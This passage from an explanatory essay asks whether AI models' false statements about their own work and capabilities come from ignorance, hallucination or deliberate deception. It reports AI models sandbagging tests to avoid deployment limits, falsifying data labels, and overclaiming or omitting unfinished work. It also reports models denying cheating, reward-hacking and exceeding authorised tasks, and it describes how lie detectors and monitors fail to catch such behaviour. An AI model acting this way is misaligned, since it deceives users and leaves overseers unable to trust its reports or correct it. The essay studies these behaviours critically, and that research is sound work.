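"Panicked" also implies that a certain state caused the agent to run the command. People often use the word to explain a rash mistake, so a model that has learned from their writing can produce it without having been in that state. The agent also wrote it after the event, in reply to an angry customer. The word is therefore evidence of what kind of explanation fits the conversation, not of fear or any motive for the deletion.

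Models have given false explanations of their own behaviour in cases where researchers could check them. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1, and o3 blamed a copying error, both explanations a person might have given. Neither example involves a deleted database. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes chatbots as weak at monitoring their own thinking, but it is about their confidence in their answers, not their excuses.

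Researchers could test a confession by giving another model the transcript of the deletion, presented as its own, and asking it to explain why it deleted the data. If that model also wrote "I panicked", the original confession could have come entirely from the transcript. The same doubt would apply to Lemkin's report that the agent admitted lying on purpose, because accusing a model of lying encourages it to admit to lying, just as asking about panic would encourage it to admit to panicking.

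### Errors that vary and errors that lean one way

A model with no grounds for an answer may answer inconsistently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word "confabulation" for hallucinations in which a model gives arbitrary or incompatible answers to the same question, as DeepSeek did when it gave three different birthdays. Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) warns that a model's answers about its own capabilities can also vary slightly when the same prompt is repeated.

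If the account is right, false answers should also follow the wording of the question. Naboulsi's models showed this pattern when a prompt asked for sources. Moon's models were erratic in another way. Without the line about abstaining, one of them treated up to 40% of questions inconsistently. For example, it would decline at one threshold and then answer at a higher one, though no fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify both choices.

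A consistent answer doesn't rule out hallucination, though, because a model that has learned an outdated rule may repeat it in every run without checking the product.

Errors that consistently make the model look good are harder to explain as hallucination. An agent with only a vague record of which files it read should sometimes claim too few and sometimes too many. In OverclaimBench, agents that had skipped files claimed a complete review more than half the time, a more lopsided result than random invention would produce.

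Kalai and colleagues' argument can account for some of this, because a test that gives no credit for admitting failure favours models that claim success. But a false report helps only if a person or another model reads it and believes it. SWE-bench runs tests on an agent's code, so a false "all fixed" earns nothing extra. Naboulsi trained a simple preference model to judge answers by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, mostly because they cited more. Training against such a judge could teach a model to make impressive false claims without the model representing the truth and choosing to hide it. Naboulsi doesn't show that this happened or claim that the models intended to deceive.

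The Replit agent said that it had destroyed every version of the database, which made its mistake look worse than it was. That fits a model acting out a catastrophe better than one trying to look competent. But this explanation is too flexible. If the agent had wrongly promised that a rollback would fix everything, we could just as easily have said that it was following the script of a reassuring support worker. Lemkin's unpublished prompts would help show which script it was following.

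## Do models ever misstate their capabilities on purpose?

Models can misstate their capabilities to serve a goal. In experiments, they have hidden skills during tests when researchers told them to or gave them a reason to. The evidence that they do this without an instruction or a supplied reason is much weaker, although the newest models still mislead users about their work. Some of that behavior may come from training that rewarded work for looking successful, which makes it hard to classify as either accidental or deliberate.

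### Models told to fail

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues published a study of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test or understating one's ability. They asked models about hazardous subjects, instructing them either to answer correctly or to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), models told to hold back gave more wrong answers, though they readily gave the right ones when told to answer correctly.

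Ignorance can't explain those wrong answers, because the same model had the right ones. The wrong answers meet the definition of strategic misrepresentation, but their purpose was obedience. Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, object that the experiment doesn't rule out the much more ordinary explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

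The study still matters to anyone who relies on test scores, because whoever writes a model's instructions could make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September, seems able to underperform on request without alerting monitors designed to spot it. According to Transformer, OpenAI also wrote that it would probably fail to catch Astra underperforming covertly. Transformer quotes an OpenAI researcher who worries that the model already does this.

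### Models shown a reason to fail

In December 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave a model a motive to underperform without instructing it to. Its instructions gave it the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. It also learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50% on an arithmetic test. Summerfield and colleagues report that it did worse with this information than without it, and that its written reasoning included a statement that it needed to underperform.

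That reasoning is better evidence that the wrong answers were deliberate than a low score alone, because it links them to a purpose. But Apollo had supplied the goal, the threat to it and the way to avoid that threat.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) describes a version with no stated goal. Mistral Large, a commercial model, receives a developer's note that a score above 5% in arithmetic will trigger training to remove its knowledge of arithmetic and related fields. It then receives a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the control version, the note warns that the developers won't deploy the model if it does too poorly. The control is needed because any alarming note might distract a model and lower its score. If the score drops only when high scores are penalized, distraction isn't the cause.

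The researchers also wrote the model's earlier steps for it, including opening the note, so that every run would contain the same information. Their experiment therefore tests how a model responds to a reason to fail, but not whether it would look for one.

A model may also take such a note as a hint. In a forum comment, Højmark, a researcher at Apollo, described a model that often tried to work out what a test was for so that it could pass. In a sandbagging test, it often seemed to conclude that it was supposed to do badly, so it deliberately answered wrong to give the testers what it thought they wanted. Testers can't tell from a low score alone whether a model is protecting itself or trying to please them.

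These experiments scored answers to arithmetic problems, not statements about ability, such as a reply to "How good are you at arithmetic?" A model that deliberately fails a test to avoid retraining would probably also understate its skill if asked, but that is a prediction. A more direct test would be easy to run.

### What testers found in 2026

Apollo also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in six environments designed to elicit strategic deception and sabotage. OpenAI reports one result in detail. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction.

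Apollo then ran the task another 20,000 times with an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified nothing. If the explanation had made no difference, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, so the drop to zero isn't due to chance. This fits deliberate falsification better than random invention, but the explanation also showed that accuracy mattered, which could have made a merely careless model more careful.

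OpenAI found similar results in its own tests. In coding tasks chosen to tempt models into dishonesty, Sol made misleading statements four times as often as Astra. These included false reports of work and false claims about which tools the model had. When a task needed a search tool that was unavailable, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as Astra. Both comparisons are for the models' highest reasoning setting.

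These tests count misleading statements without establishing why the model made them. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, neither Astra nor Sol received a flag at that level. Astra received low-severity flags, which typically concern things like overclaimed success, on 13.62% of tasks, and Sol on 19.46%. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading the user's instructions too permissively.

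That is the best available evidence against widespread scheming in everyday work, but OpenAI judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, so a plan the model never wrote down would be hard to find. The same document reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than its predecessors' to contain incriminating information.

Astra's reasoning also often includes the suspicion that it is in a test. This happened in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo had only three days for its work and doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

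Anthropic's assessments of its own models are reassuring but broad. In a February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the model had "dangerous coherent goals" or was good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the report on a model released between those two, argues that some of the report's conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. One reason is that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

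The UK AI Security Institute tested whether five leading models would cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five did, and that most would not admit it when asked. Denying something when asked directly looks more strategic than leaving it out of a summary. Still, the models may have denied cheating because a denial fits the role of a competent assistant, without weighing what they stood to gain.

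### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, partly because of how the model described its own work. Following a Wall Street Journal report, Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

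Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". The model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the Journal did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The coverage gives no rates, so outsiders can't tell how often the model misreported its work.

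OpenAI uses the word "deceptive" whatever the motive, so the word doesn't show whether a model misstated its capabilities on purpose. The press accounts contain no claim that GPT-6.1 Astra understated its abilities or that OpenAI found a plan behind the model's reports.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's phrase for stopping before a task is finished. That improvement suggests a possible cause, since training that pushes a model to get past every obstacle might also teach it to play the obstacles down afterwards. This is speculation, as OpenAI said it still had to investigate what had gone wrong.

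OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says both models were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". If OpenAI's tests can establish that the model knew about an obstacle, ignorance doesn't explain the omission, but omitting an obstacle is still weaker evidence of purpose than denying one.

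The same model rarely engaged in reward hacking, which means finding a way to raise its score without doing the task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, from December 2026, gives results from the security company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model can evidently cheat very little and still leave things out of its reports. Reward hacking is also different from lying, despite the article's headline, because an agent that openly described its shortcut would still count as a reward hacker.

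### Training that rewards looking successful

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt says he had mostly been using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult jobs whose results are hard to check. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and try some variations, it often skipped substantial parts and didn't mention this in its report. It typically skipped the parts it was most likely to get wrong.

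Greenblatt calls this apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way". If he asks one whether it followed all the instructions, it typically admits straight away that it didn't. So the information was available to the model, but its quick admission suggests that it wasn't lying deliberately.

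Greenblatt reports that models are less forthcoming with AI reviewers than with humans. They often make excuses to an AI reviewer, such as time limits that don't exist, but respond quickly when a human hints that something is missing. The UK institute found instead that most models denied cheating even when asked. However, Greenblatt asked about unfinished work in his own projects, while the institute asked about cheating in a test, and they used different models.

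Training could produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a reward that added up separate components, some of which a model could earn without a correct answer. In one run, the reward stayed at 0.50 while accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The guide says the model "is not adversarial", because it had simply learned to do what was rewarded. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) makes the same point about training on written reasoning, which may teach a model to sound careful without making its actual workings any more visible.

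Honesty can lose out even when the reward pays for it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies training in which a valid attempt at a problem pays r and an honest response pays b. If an attempt is valid with probability p, it earns pr on average, so attempting pays better once

p > b/r.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a valid attempt and 0.6 for being honest. If its attempts are valid 57% of the time, it does slightly better by being honest. If practice raises that rate to 69%, the model does better by attempting everything, including the problems it can't do.

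The experiment began from much the same position, with the average reward for an attempt at 95% of the reward for honesty. By the end of training, the model's attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than at the start, almost entirely because it had improved and only slightly because it had become more selective. During training, the share of honest responses fell from 37–51% to 4–15%, then recovered slowly. The model bluffed more because getting better at the task made bluffing more rewarding, not because anyone taught it to bluff.

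### Does the model track what its grader wants?

Seeking reward is different from having a habit that training happened to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project by Apollo and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader may be the system that scores the model in training, or one that evaluates or monitors it later.

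The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, papers and textbooks that described opposite situations. They did this rather than telling the model what the grader wants, which isn't a reliable test because models can discount claims in their context.

| | The grader rewards | OpenAI's leadership wants |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | Completing the task at any cost | Honesty |
| Other copy | Honesty | Completing the task at any cost |

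The measure is how much more often a behaviour appears in the copy whose grader rewards it:

grader gap = rate(grader for, leadership against) − rate(grader against, leadership for)

If one copy were honest in 90% of runs and the other in 30%, the gap would be 60 points. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its developer's leadership would have a negative gap.

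The researchers applied this to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. Early in training, the model's honesty depended little on what it believed the grader wanted, but late in training it depended on this heavily.

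The method passed a sensible check, in which an open model that Redwood had trained to reward-hack showed an average gap of 86 points on a coding-style preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The trend also fits several reports, cited by Højmark and colleagues, that models in training explicitly reason about what their grader wants. One is an evaluation of GPT-5.6 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. But Højmark and colleagues call such reasoning a poor measure by itself, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

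This is the strongest evidence that training alone can make honesty conditional. However, it comes from unfinished versions of an older model, and it concerns broken promises and falsified records, not statements about ability. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* draws from it the worrying inference that visible misbehaviour may be falling partly because models are getting better at doing what they think the grader rewards.

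*Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a related experiment. Training widened the gap between how well a model complied with a policy when monitored and when not, even though the reward covered only compliance and the quality of the work. The researchers had first given the model, a version of Kimi K2.6, traits chosen to make this plausible, so the result shows that ordinary rewards can amplify such a tendency, but not that ordinary models start with one.

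### Neither a mistake nor a plan

"Hallucination" is an incomplete description of an overstated report, because the model often had the facts, admits them when asked, and makes errors that mostly favour itself. But misrepresentation is strategic only if it serves a goal the model has, and training may have favoured these overstatements without giving the model such a goal. Natural selection similarly favoured owl-like eye markings on some butterflies because they frighten birds, though the butterflies don't plan to deceive them.

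Greenblatt suspects that the behaviour he sees comes more from a jumble of learned drives and heuristics, together with motivated reasoning, than from anything the model is actively pursuing. The essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes* goes further and calls the behaviour "reflex-like". It argues that someone pursuing a goal changes tactics when the situation changes, but these models keep overselling to users who plainly dislike it.

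That is a good argument against the idea that the model is trying to please the user, but a weaker one against reward-seeking. A model trying to satisfy its grader may well ignore the user, as the late o3 checkpoints often did. A fairer test of whether overselling is a reflex would change what the model believes about the grader and see whether the overselling changed too.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might also care about being deployed, regardless of the reward it gets. Such a model would have reason to overstate its skills to a company choosing between products, and to understate them in Apollo's arithmetic test, where a high score ruled out deployment. Whether a model overstates or understates its skills therefore doesn't reveal its motive.

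### The sceptics' case

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers eagerly collected such stories. Then Herb Terrace, who had trained a chimpanzee called Nim, systematically reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues don't rule out scheming, and they want better experiments because they take the risk seriously.

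Their first complaint is that stories get exaggerated as people retell them. In a well-known example, GPT-4 pretended to be a blind person so that a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit would solve an online puzzle for it. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and had to browse the web for the model, which couldn't do so itself. The prompts are not public, so nobody else can tell how strongly the researcher hinted at the lie.

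Summerfield and colleagues also argue that many experiments give the model its goal. A model told to pursue one aim at all costs, and then shown that its developers want another, has contradictory instructions, so it will disobey one of them whatever it does. They suggest imagining the same conflict with harmless content. If a model's instructions recommend one dessert and it then reads that another is better, it may waver between them, but nobody would call that scheming.

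The objection works well against the experiments in which models had orders or incentives to fail, but less well against GPT-6.1 Astra or Greenblatt's projects, where the task included no instruction to mislead anyone. A sceptic has to explain those cases another way, such as by honest error or careless training.

Models may also be acting out a familiar story. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, a model managing a share portfolio received an insider tip while under pressure from its boss, and sometimes hid the tip when it reported a trade. The model has presumably read many similar stories about Wall Street. Playing a gangster convincingly doesn't make an actor one or predict how the actor will behave at home, and the same may be true of a model playing a dishonest trader. Imitating fiction is a weaker explanation when a model skips the hard part of a research project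 and doesn't mention it, because few stories are about that, though many real reports may contain similar omissions.

Summerfield and colleagues think that words implying intention, such as "pretending" and "willing", often go beyond the findings. For example, one study reported "spontaneous deception" when a model failed to tell an auditor about a request it had received. But the model may never have regarded the request as unethical, and so may have had no reason to hide it.

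### Is a functional notion of intention enough?

One reply is that intention doesn't require consciousness or a fixed character. On a functional account, a chess program intends to capture the queen if it chose its move because the move leads to the capture, and would have chosen a different move if the queen had been elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues use a definition of this type, which lets them measure reward-seeking without deciding whether models really want anything, or whether a model values its grader's approval for its own sake or only as a means.

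On this account, a false statement about ability is intentional if the model answers correctly when nothing is at stake and gives the false answer only when it gains something by it. Calling the statement intentional is then more informative than calling it wrong, because it predicts that the model will stop giving the false answer when the gain disappears. Where nobody has tested that prediction, the sceptics are right that the word "intentional" makes the claim more dramatic but no more informative.

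Under this account, it is hard to tell deliberate lying from acting. A model playing a dishonest trader will lie when the plot gives the trader a reason to and tell the truth when it doesn't, so within the story it passes the test for lying on purpose. This may not matter to users, since a false report does the same damage whatever role the model is playing. But it matters for prediction, because a small change of scene could make the model stop playing the role. Højmark and colleagues partly guarded against this by training a model to have different background beliefs, so that the prompt didn't have to supply the motive. However, their honesty tests still used invented scenes that included a temptation to lie.

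A narrow habit can also look purposeful. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. If an experimenter varied only the difficulty of the tests, the model would seem to cheat whenever cheating increased its reward. To show that the model was pursuing a goal, the experimenter would have to test whether it also used an unfamiliar way to reach that goal.

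The functional account also groups wrong answers given out of obedience with those given for self-protection. Van der Weij's models, Apollo's mathematician and the model that thought it was supposed to fail all gave wrong answers for a purpose. Only the mathematician's purpose conflicted with what its testers wanted, and Apollo had given it that purpose. So the functional account is enough to establish that some misstatements are deliberate, but not that a model has aims of its own, which is what most people are worried about when they ask whether an AI lied.

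### What could a false "it can't be restored" achieve?

If the Replit agent lied when it told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore his database, the lie should have had a purpose. It was probably not meant to hide the deletion, because the agent had already admitted to that, and saying that the data was safe would have hidden it better. The claim also didn't make the agent look successful, and Lemkin could disprove it by trying the rollback.

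Avoiding further work is a more plausible motive. Greenblatt has seen models "make up nonsensical excuses for stopping early", and he suggests that training may have rewarded finishing sooner or penalised long responses. Claiming that a task is impossible lets a model stop while appearing to report a result. Training like GPT-5's, which rewarded admissions that a task was impossible, could strengthen this tendency if the grader sometimes accepts false admissions. But this motive seems to fit Lemkin's case less well, because he could run the rollback himself and the agent needed only one sentence to tell him about it.

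An agent that had just wrecked a database might also exaggerate the danger of further risky operations to discourage them. But the agent reportedly said that a rollback was impossible, rather than unwise.

There is no direct evidence for any of these motives. No study or incident described here shows a model that internally represented data as recoverable but told the data's owner otherwise to gain something. The excuses Greenblatt collected come closest, but he says it is hard to tell whether the models believed them.

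## How can the three explanations be told apart?

An experimenter can try to tell the explanations apart by changing the circumstances in which a model makes a false statement and seeing whether the statement changes too. Suppose an agent has falsely written "This data can't be restored." The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Ignorance | Hallucination | Strategic misrepresentation |
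|---|---|---|---|
| Ask where nothing is at stake | The same error | An error, perhaps a different one | The right answer |
| Repeat the question many times | The same error each time, if the model learned an outdated rule | Varying answers, or one familiar-sounding error | The same false answer for as long as it pays |
| Supply the missing fact | The right answer | Often the right answer, but some errors remain | The false answer, while it still pays |
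| Change what the model gains | No change | No change, unless the new wording suggests another answer | The false answer comes and goes with the gain |
| Examine the reasoning or activations | No trace of the right answer | No sign of a check, or the right answer present but unused | The right answer, and a reason for withholding it |

No single test distinguishes all three explanations. Asking a model about its capabilities when nothing is at stake can reveal strategic misreporting, but a model that is ignorant or hallucinating may still answer wrongly. Giving the model the correct information helps to distinguish ignorance from hallucination, but only partly, because the two often occur together.

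### Asking when nothing is at stake

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI built a large test around this comparison. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement. Separate, neutral prompts ask the model about the same fact. If S is what the model states under pressure and B is its neutral answer, it has lied when

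S ≠ B.

The true poverty rate doesn't enter into this. A model that wrongly puts the rate below 5% in both settings is inaccurate but honest.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models and list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate about the facts but tended to lie more often. Another model extracted S and B from the replies, and its labels matched human labels in 86.4% of a sample of 150.

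Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished examples, the top score is 96.3 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Progress is uneven, though. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists 88.3% for one open model, gpt-oss-120b, and around 45% for the others it tested. The blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes tests of seven newer models. Most still fit the old pattern, in which honesty falls as scale increases, but two were far more honest than that pattern predicts.

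A model can score high without usually telling the truth under pressure, because the score is 100 minus the percentage of lies. Evasive replies therefore count in the model's favour, as do cases where its neutral answers are inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, which gives it a score of 73.4, yet no model in the original results was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. In a forum discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader proposed a score that ignores evasions. The reply was that an appendix already leaves out the inconsistent cases, but that doing this in the main results would mean comparing models on different examples.

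A lie in MASK isn't always strategic either. Scale Labs says that 15 to 25% of the prompts in most categories contain a direct request for the false position, as do about half in the disinformation category. In another fifth of the unpublished examples, the model is told to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. A model that complies may just be following instructions, as van der Weij's models were when they failed tests on request.

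MASK also concerns facts about the world, not the model's own abilities, and its scores may not carry over to other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a game of deception and found no statistically significant relationship. According to the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 with a MASK lying rate of 71.9%, although its own limit was 50%. xAI's defence was that people would use the model for coding, not as a general assistant. This is not very reassuring, because coding agents often misreport their work.

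The MASK leaderboard includes the two models that reportedly ran Replit's agent. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3 and Claude Opus 4 scored 87.9. Neither model contradicted its own neutral answers often, even under prompts written to make it do so. This is only weak evidence against strategic misrepresentation in Lemkin's case, because the agent was working in a long conversation with tools and instructions that MASK doesn't reproduce.

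### Repetition, missing facts and rewards

Ren and colleagues also repeat questions in MASK. They ask the main neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the subject and don't count its statement as a lie.

Asking the same yes-or-no question three times, along with two related questions, filters out most guessing. A model that answered at random would give the same answer all three times in 25% of cases (2 × 0.5³). If it also guessed on the two related questions, it would pass all the checks only about 6% of the time. Inconsistent answers to the repeated question are therefore good evidence of hallucination. But a model that has learned an outdated rule would also pass, so consistent answers are poor evidence for any of the explanations.

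MASK deals with missing facts by putting them in the prompt. In 27% of the unpublished examples, the model's instructions privately state the fact and encourage the model to tell the user something else. In these cases, Ren and colleagues assume the model has registered the fact and don't ask for its belief. That assumption is reasonable for a short prompt but less so for a long coding session. In OverclaimBench, agents had a record of which files they had opened and still misreported which ones they were.

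A better test for capability claims would ask the agent to use the fact before reporting it. An agent that can correctly write the command to restore a checkpoint has registered that checkpoints exist. If it then tells the user there are none, ignorance is no longer a plausible explanation.

The best example of changing what the agent gains is the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, who trained copies of o3 to hold opposite beliefs about what their grader rewarded. The same method could test claims of impossibility. One copy would be trained to believe that graders reward closing a support request quickly, and the other that they reward recovering the customer's data. If the first copy said far more often than the second that recoverable data was lost, its belief about the reward would be influencing the claim, because ordinary ignorance would affect both copies equally.

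Testing both directions matters because changing an incentive also changes the text the model reads. A warning that failure will be expensive might make an agent more pessimistic simply because such warnings often appear in gloomy conversations.

### Signs of a lie inside the model

Reasoning text that reveals a motive is useful evidence, but the absence of such text doesn't rule the motive out. A model can act on something it never writes down, and some models write no reasoning at all on a given request. The UK AI Security Institute found both problems when it caught models cheating on cybersecurity tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning text in 87% of the cases where it cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of its cases.

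Researchers have therefore looked for signs of lying in models' activations. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They recorded its activations when it answered correctly, when it answered an ordinary question wrongly (a hallucination), and when it answered wrongly because the prompt told it to lie. The activations formed three distinct groups, in which hallucinations were generally closer to correct answers than lies were.

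They also found parts of the model that lying depends on. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, and switching off 12 of them reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. Adding an "honesty" pattern to the activations raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, even though the model was still prompted to lie. A later study, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), used similar methods on the larger Llama 3.3 70B and raised its MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

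Huan and colleagues' study comes closest to directly testing lying against hallucination, but it has a confound. Every lie followed a prompt that gave the model a dishonest aim, and no hallucination did, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect the prompt rather than whether the model knew better. The study also counted any wrong answer to an honest question as a hallucination, so its method wouldn't separate hallucination from ignorance.

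An investigator needs a detector that works on lies nobody requested. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested four detectors for the UK AI Security Institute, first on models prompted to lie and then on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One of the trained models deliberately did badly at mathematics in English but not in other languages, and denied this when asked, so it was lying about its own capability.

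The table gives the median balanced accuracy of the three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements cleared, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Lies a prompt asked for | Lies instilled by training |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier reading activations during the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A classifier reading activations as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
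| A classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, in which GPT-5.5 Pro read the reasoning and the reply, scored 0.82 on the trained models. Cooney and colleagues warn that their test favored this detector, because they kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief.

Training doesn't explain the whole drop. When the researchers prompted ordinary models to conceal the user's gender, two of the detectors were already close to chance, because they had learned to recognise a different style of lying. The "did you lie?" detector still scored 0.85 in that test, so training probably caused its later failure.

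Published error rates can also be unreliable. An earlier study reported that an activation detector caught at least 96% of lies while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the released code set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. Suppose one statement in 100 is a lie. Out of 10,000 statements, the detector would catch about 73 of the 100 lies and flag 99 honest statements, so most of the statements it flagged would be honest. A single flag would therefore not be enough to conclude that Replit's agent had lied.

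### Training models to confess

Another approach is to reward the model for honesty in training, then ask it about its answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its main answer and is then asked for a "confession", a report that lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so and what the model was unsure of. During training, a separate reward depends only on the honesty of the confession, so an admission doesn't lower the reward for the main answer.

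In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model writes "(12)" and "(18)" after the sentences, but the counts are wrong. These labels can fool a grader that is bad at counting. In its confession, the model reports that it didn't meet the requirement.

OpenAI then trained the model with a grader that could be fooled in this way. The model's main answers fooled the grader more often as training went on, but its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing rewards. If a false confession would fool the grader half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average if the grader accepts it more than half the time. Showing where a letter breaks the rules is usually easier than inventing a convincing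 defence of it.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a "false negative" rate of 4.4%. It defines this as the chance that the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't admit it, so the figure depends partly on how often the model breaks instructions. If the model broke instructions in 20% of runs, a 4.4% rate would mean it didn't admit doing so in 22% of those cases.

Confessions could help separate the explanations for a false "It can't be restored". A model that had guessed might write that it never checked, and one that had withheld the truth might admit that it had seen a list of checkpoints. An ignorant model would have nothing to confess, which fits OpenAI's finding that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. But a model that successfully hid its misconduct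 in both its original answer and its confession could also look confused.

The follow-up by Barak and colleagues shows that the method is weakest on sandbagging. With a newer version of the training, the model admitted most kinds of misbehaviour more fully, but it seemed to get worse on a sandbagging test. In most of those cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to stay below the score that would block its deployment. Without the motive, the admission doesn't distinguish a strategy from a mistake.

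Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly but not mention something nobody thought to ask about. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* raises the harder problem that if a model falsely confesses that everything is fine, the grader has to redo the original work to find out. Claims that something is impossible are often this hard to check. A grader that doesn't know whether the hosting company keeps old versions can't tell an honest "I found no way to restore it" from a dishonest one.

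OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and its results don't transfer to models without the training. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a description of a situation and asked how they would behave. Their answers were almost uncorrelated with what they did (0.04), and they understated their harmful behaviour. Asking afterwards can work better. When Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its last reply had been truthful, its answers agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. But models can also confess to lies they never told, which is another reason to be careful with the admission Lemkin reported. Cooney and colleagues had to filter out such cases when they trained their "did you lie?" detector.

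### Does the model have a belief to contradict?

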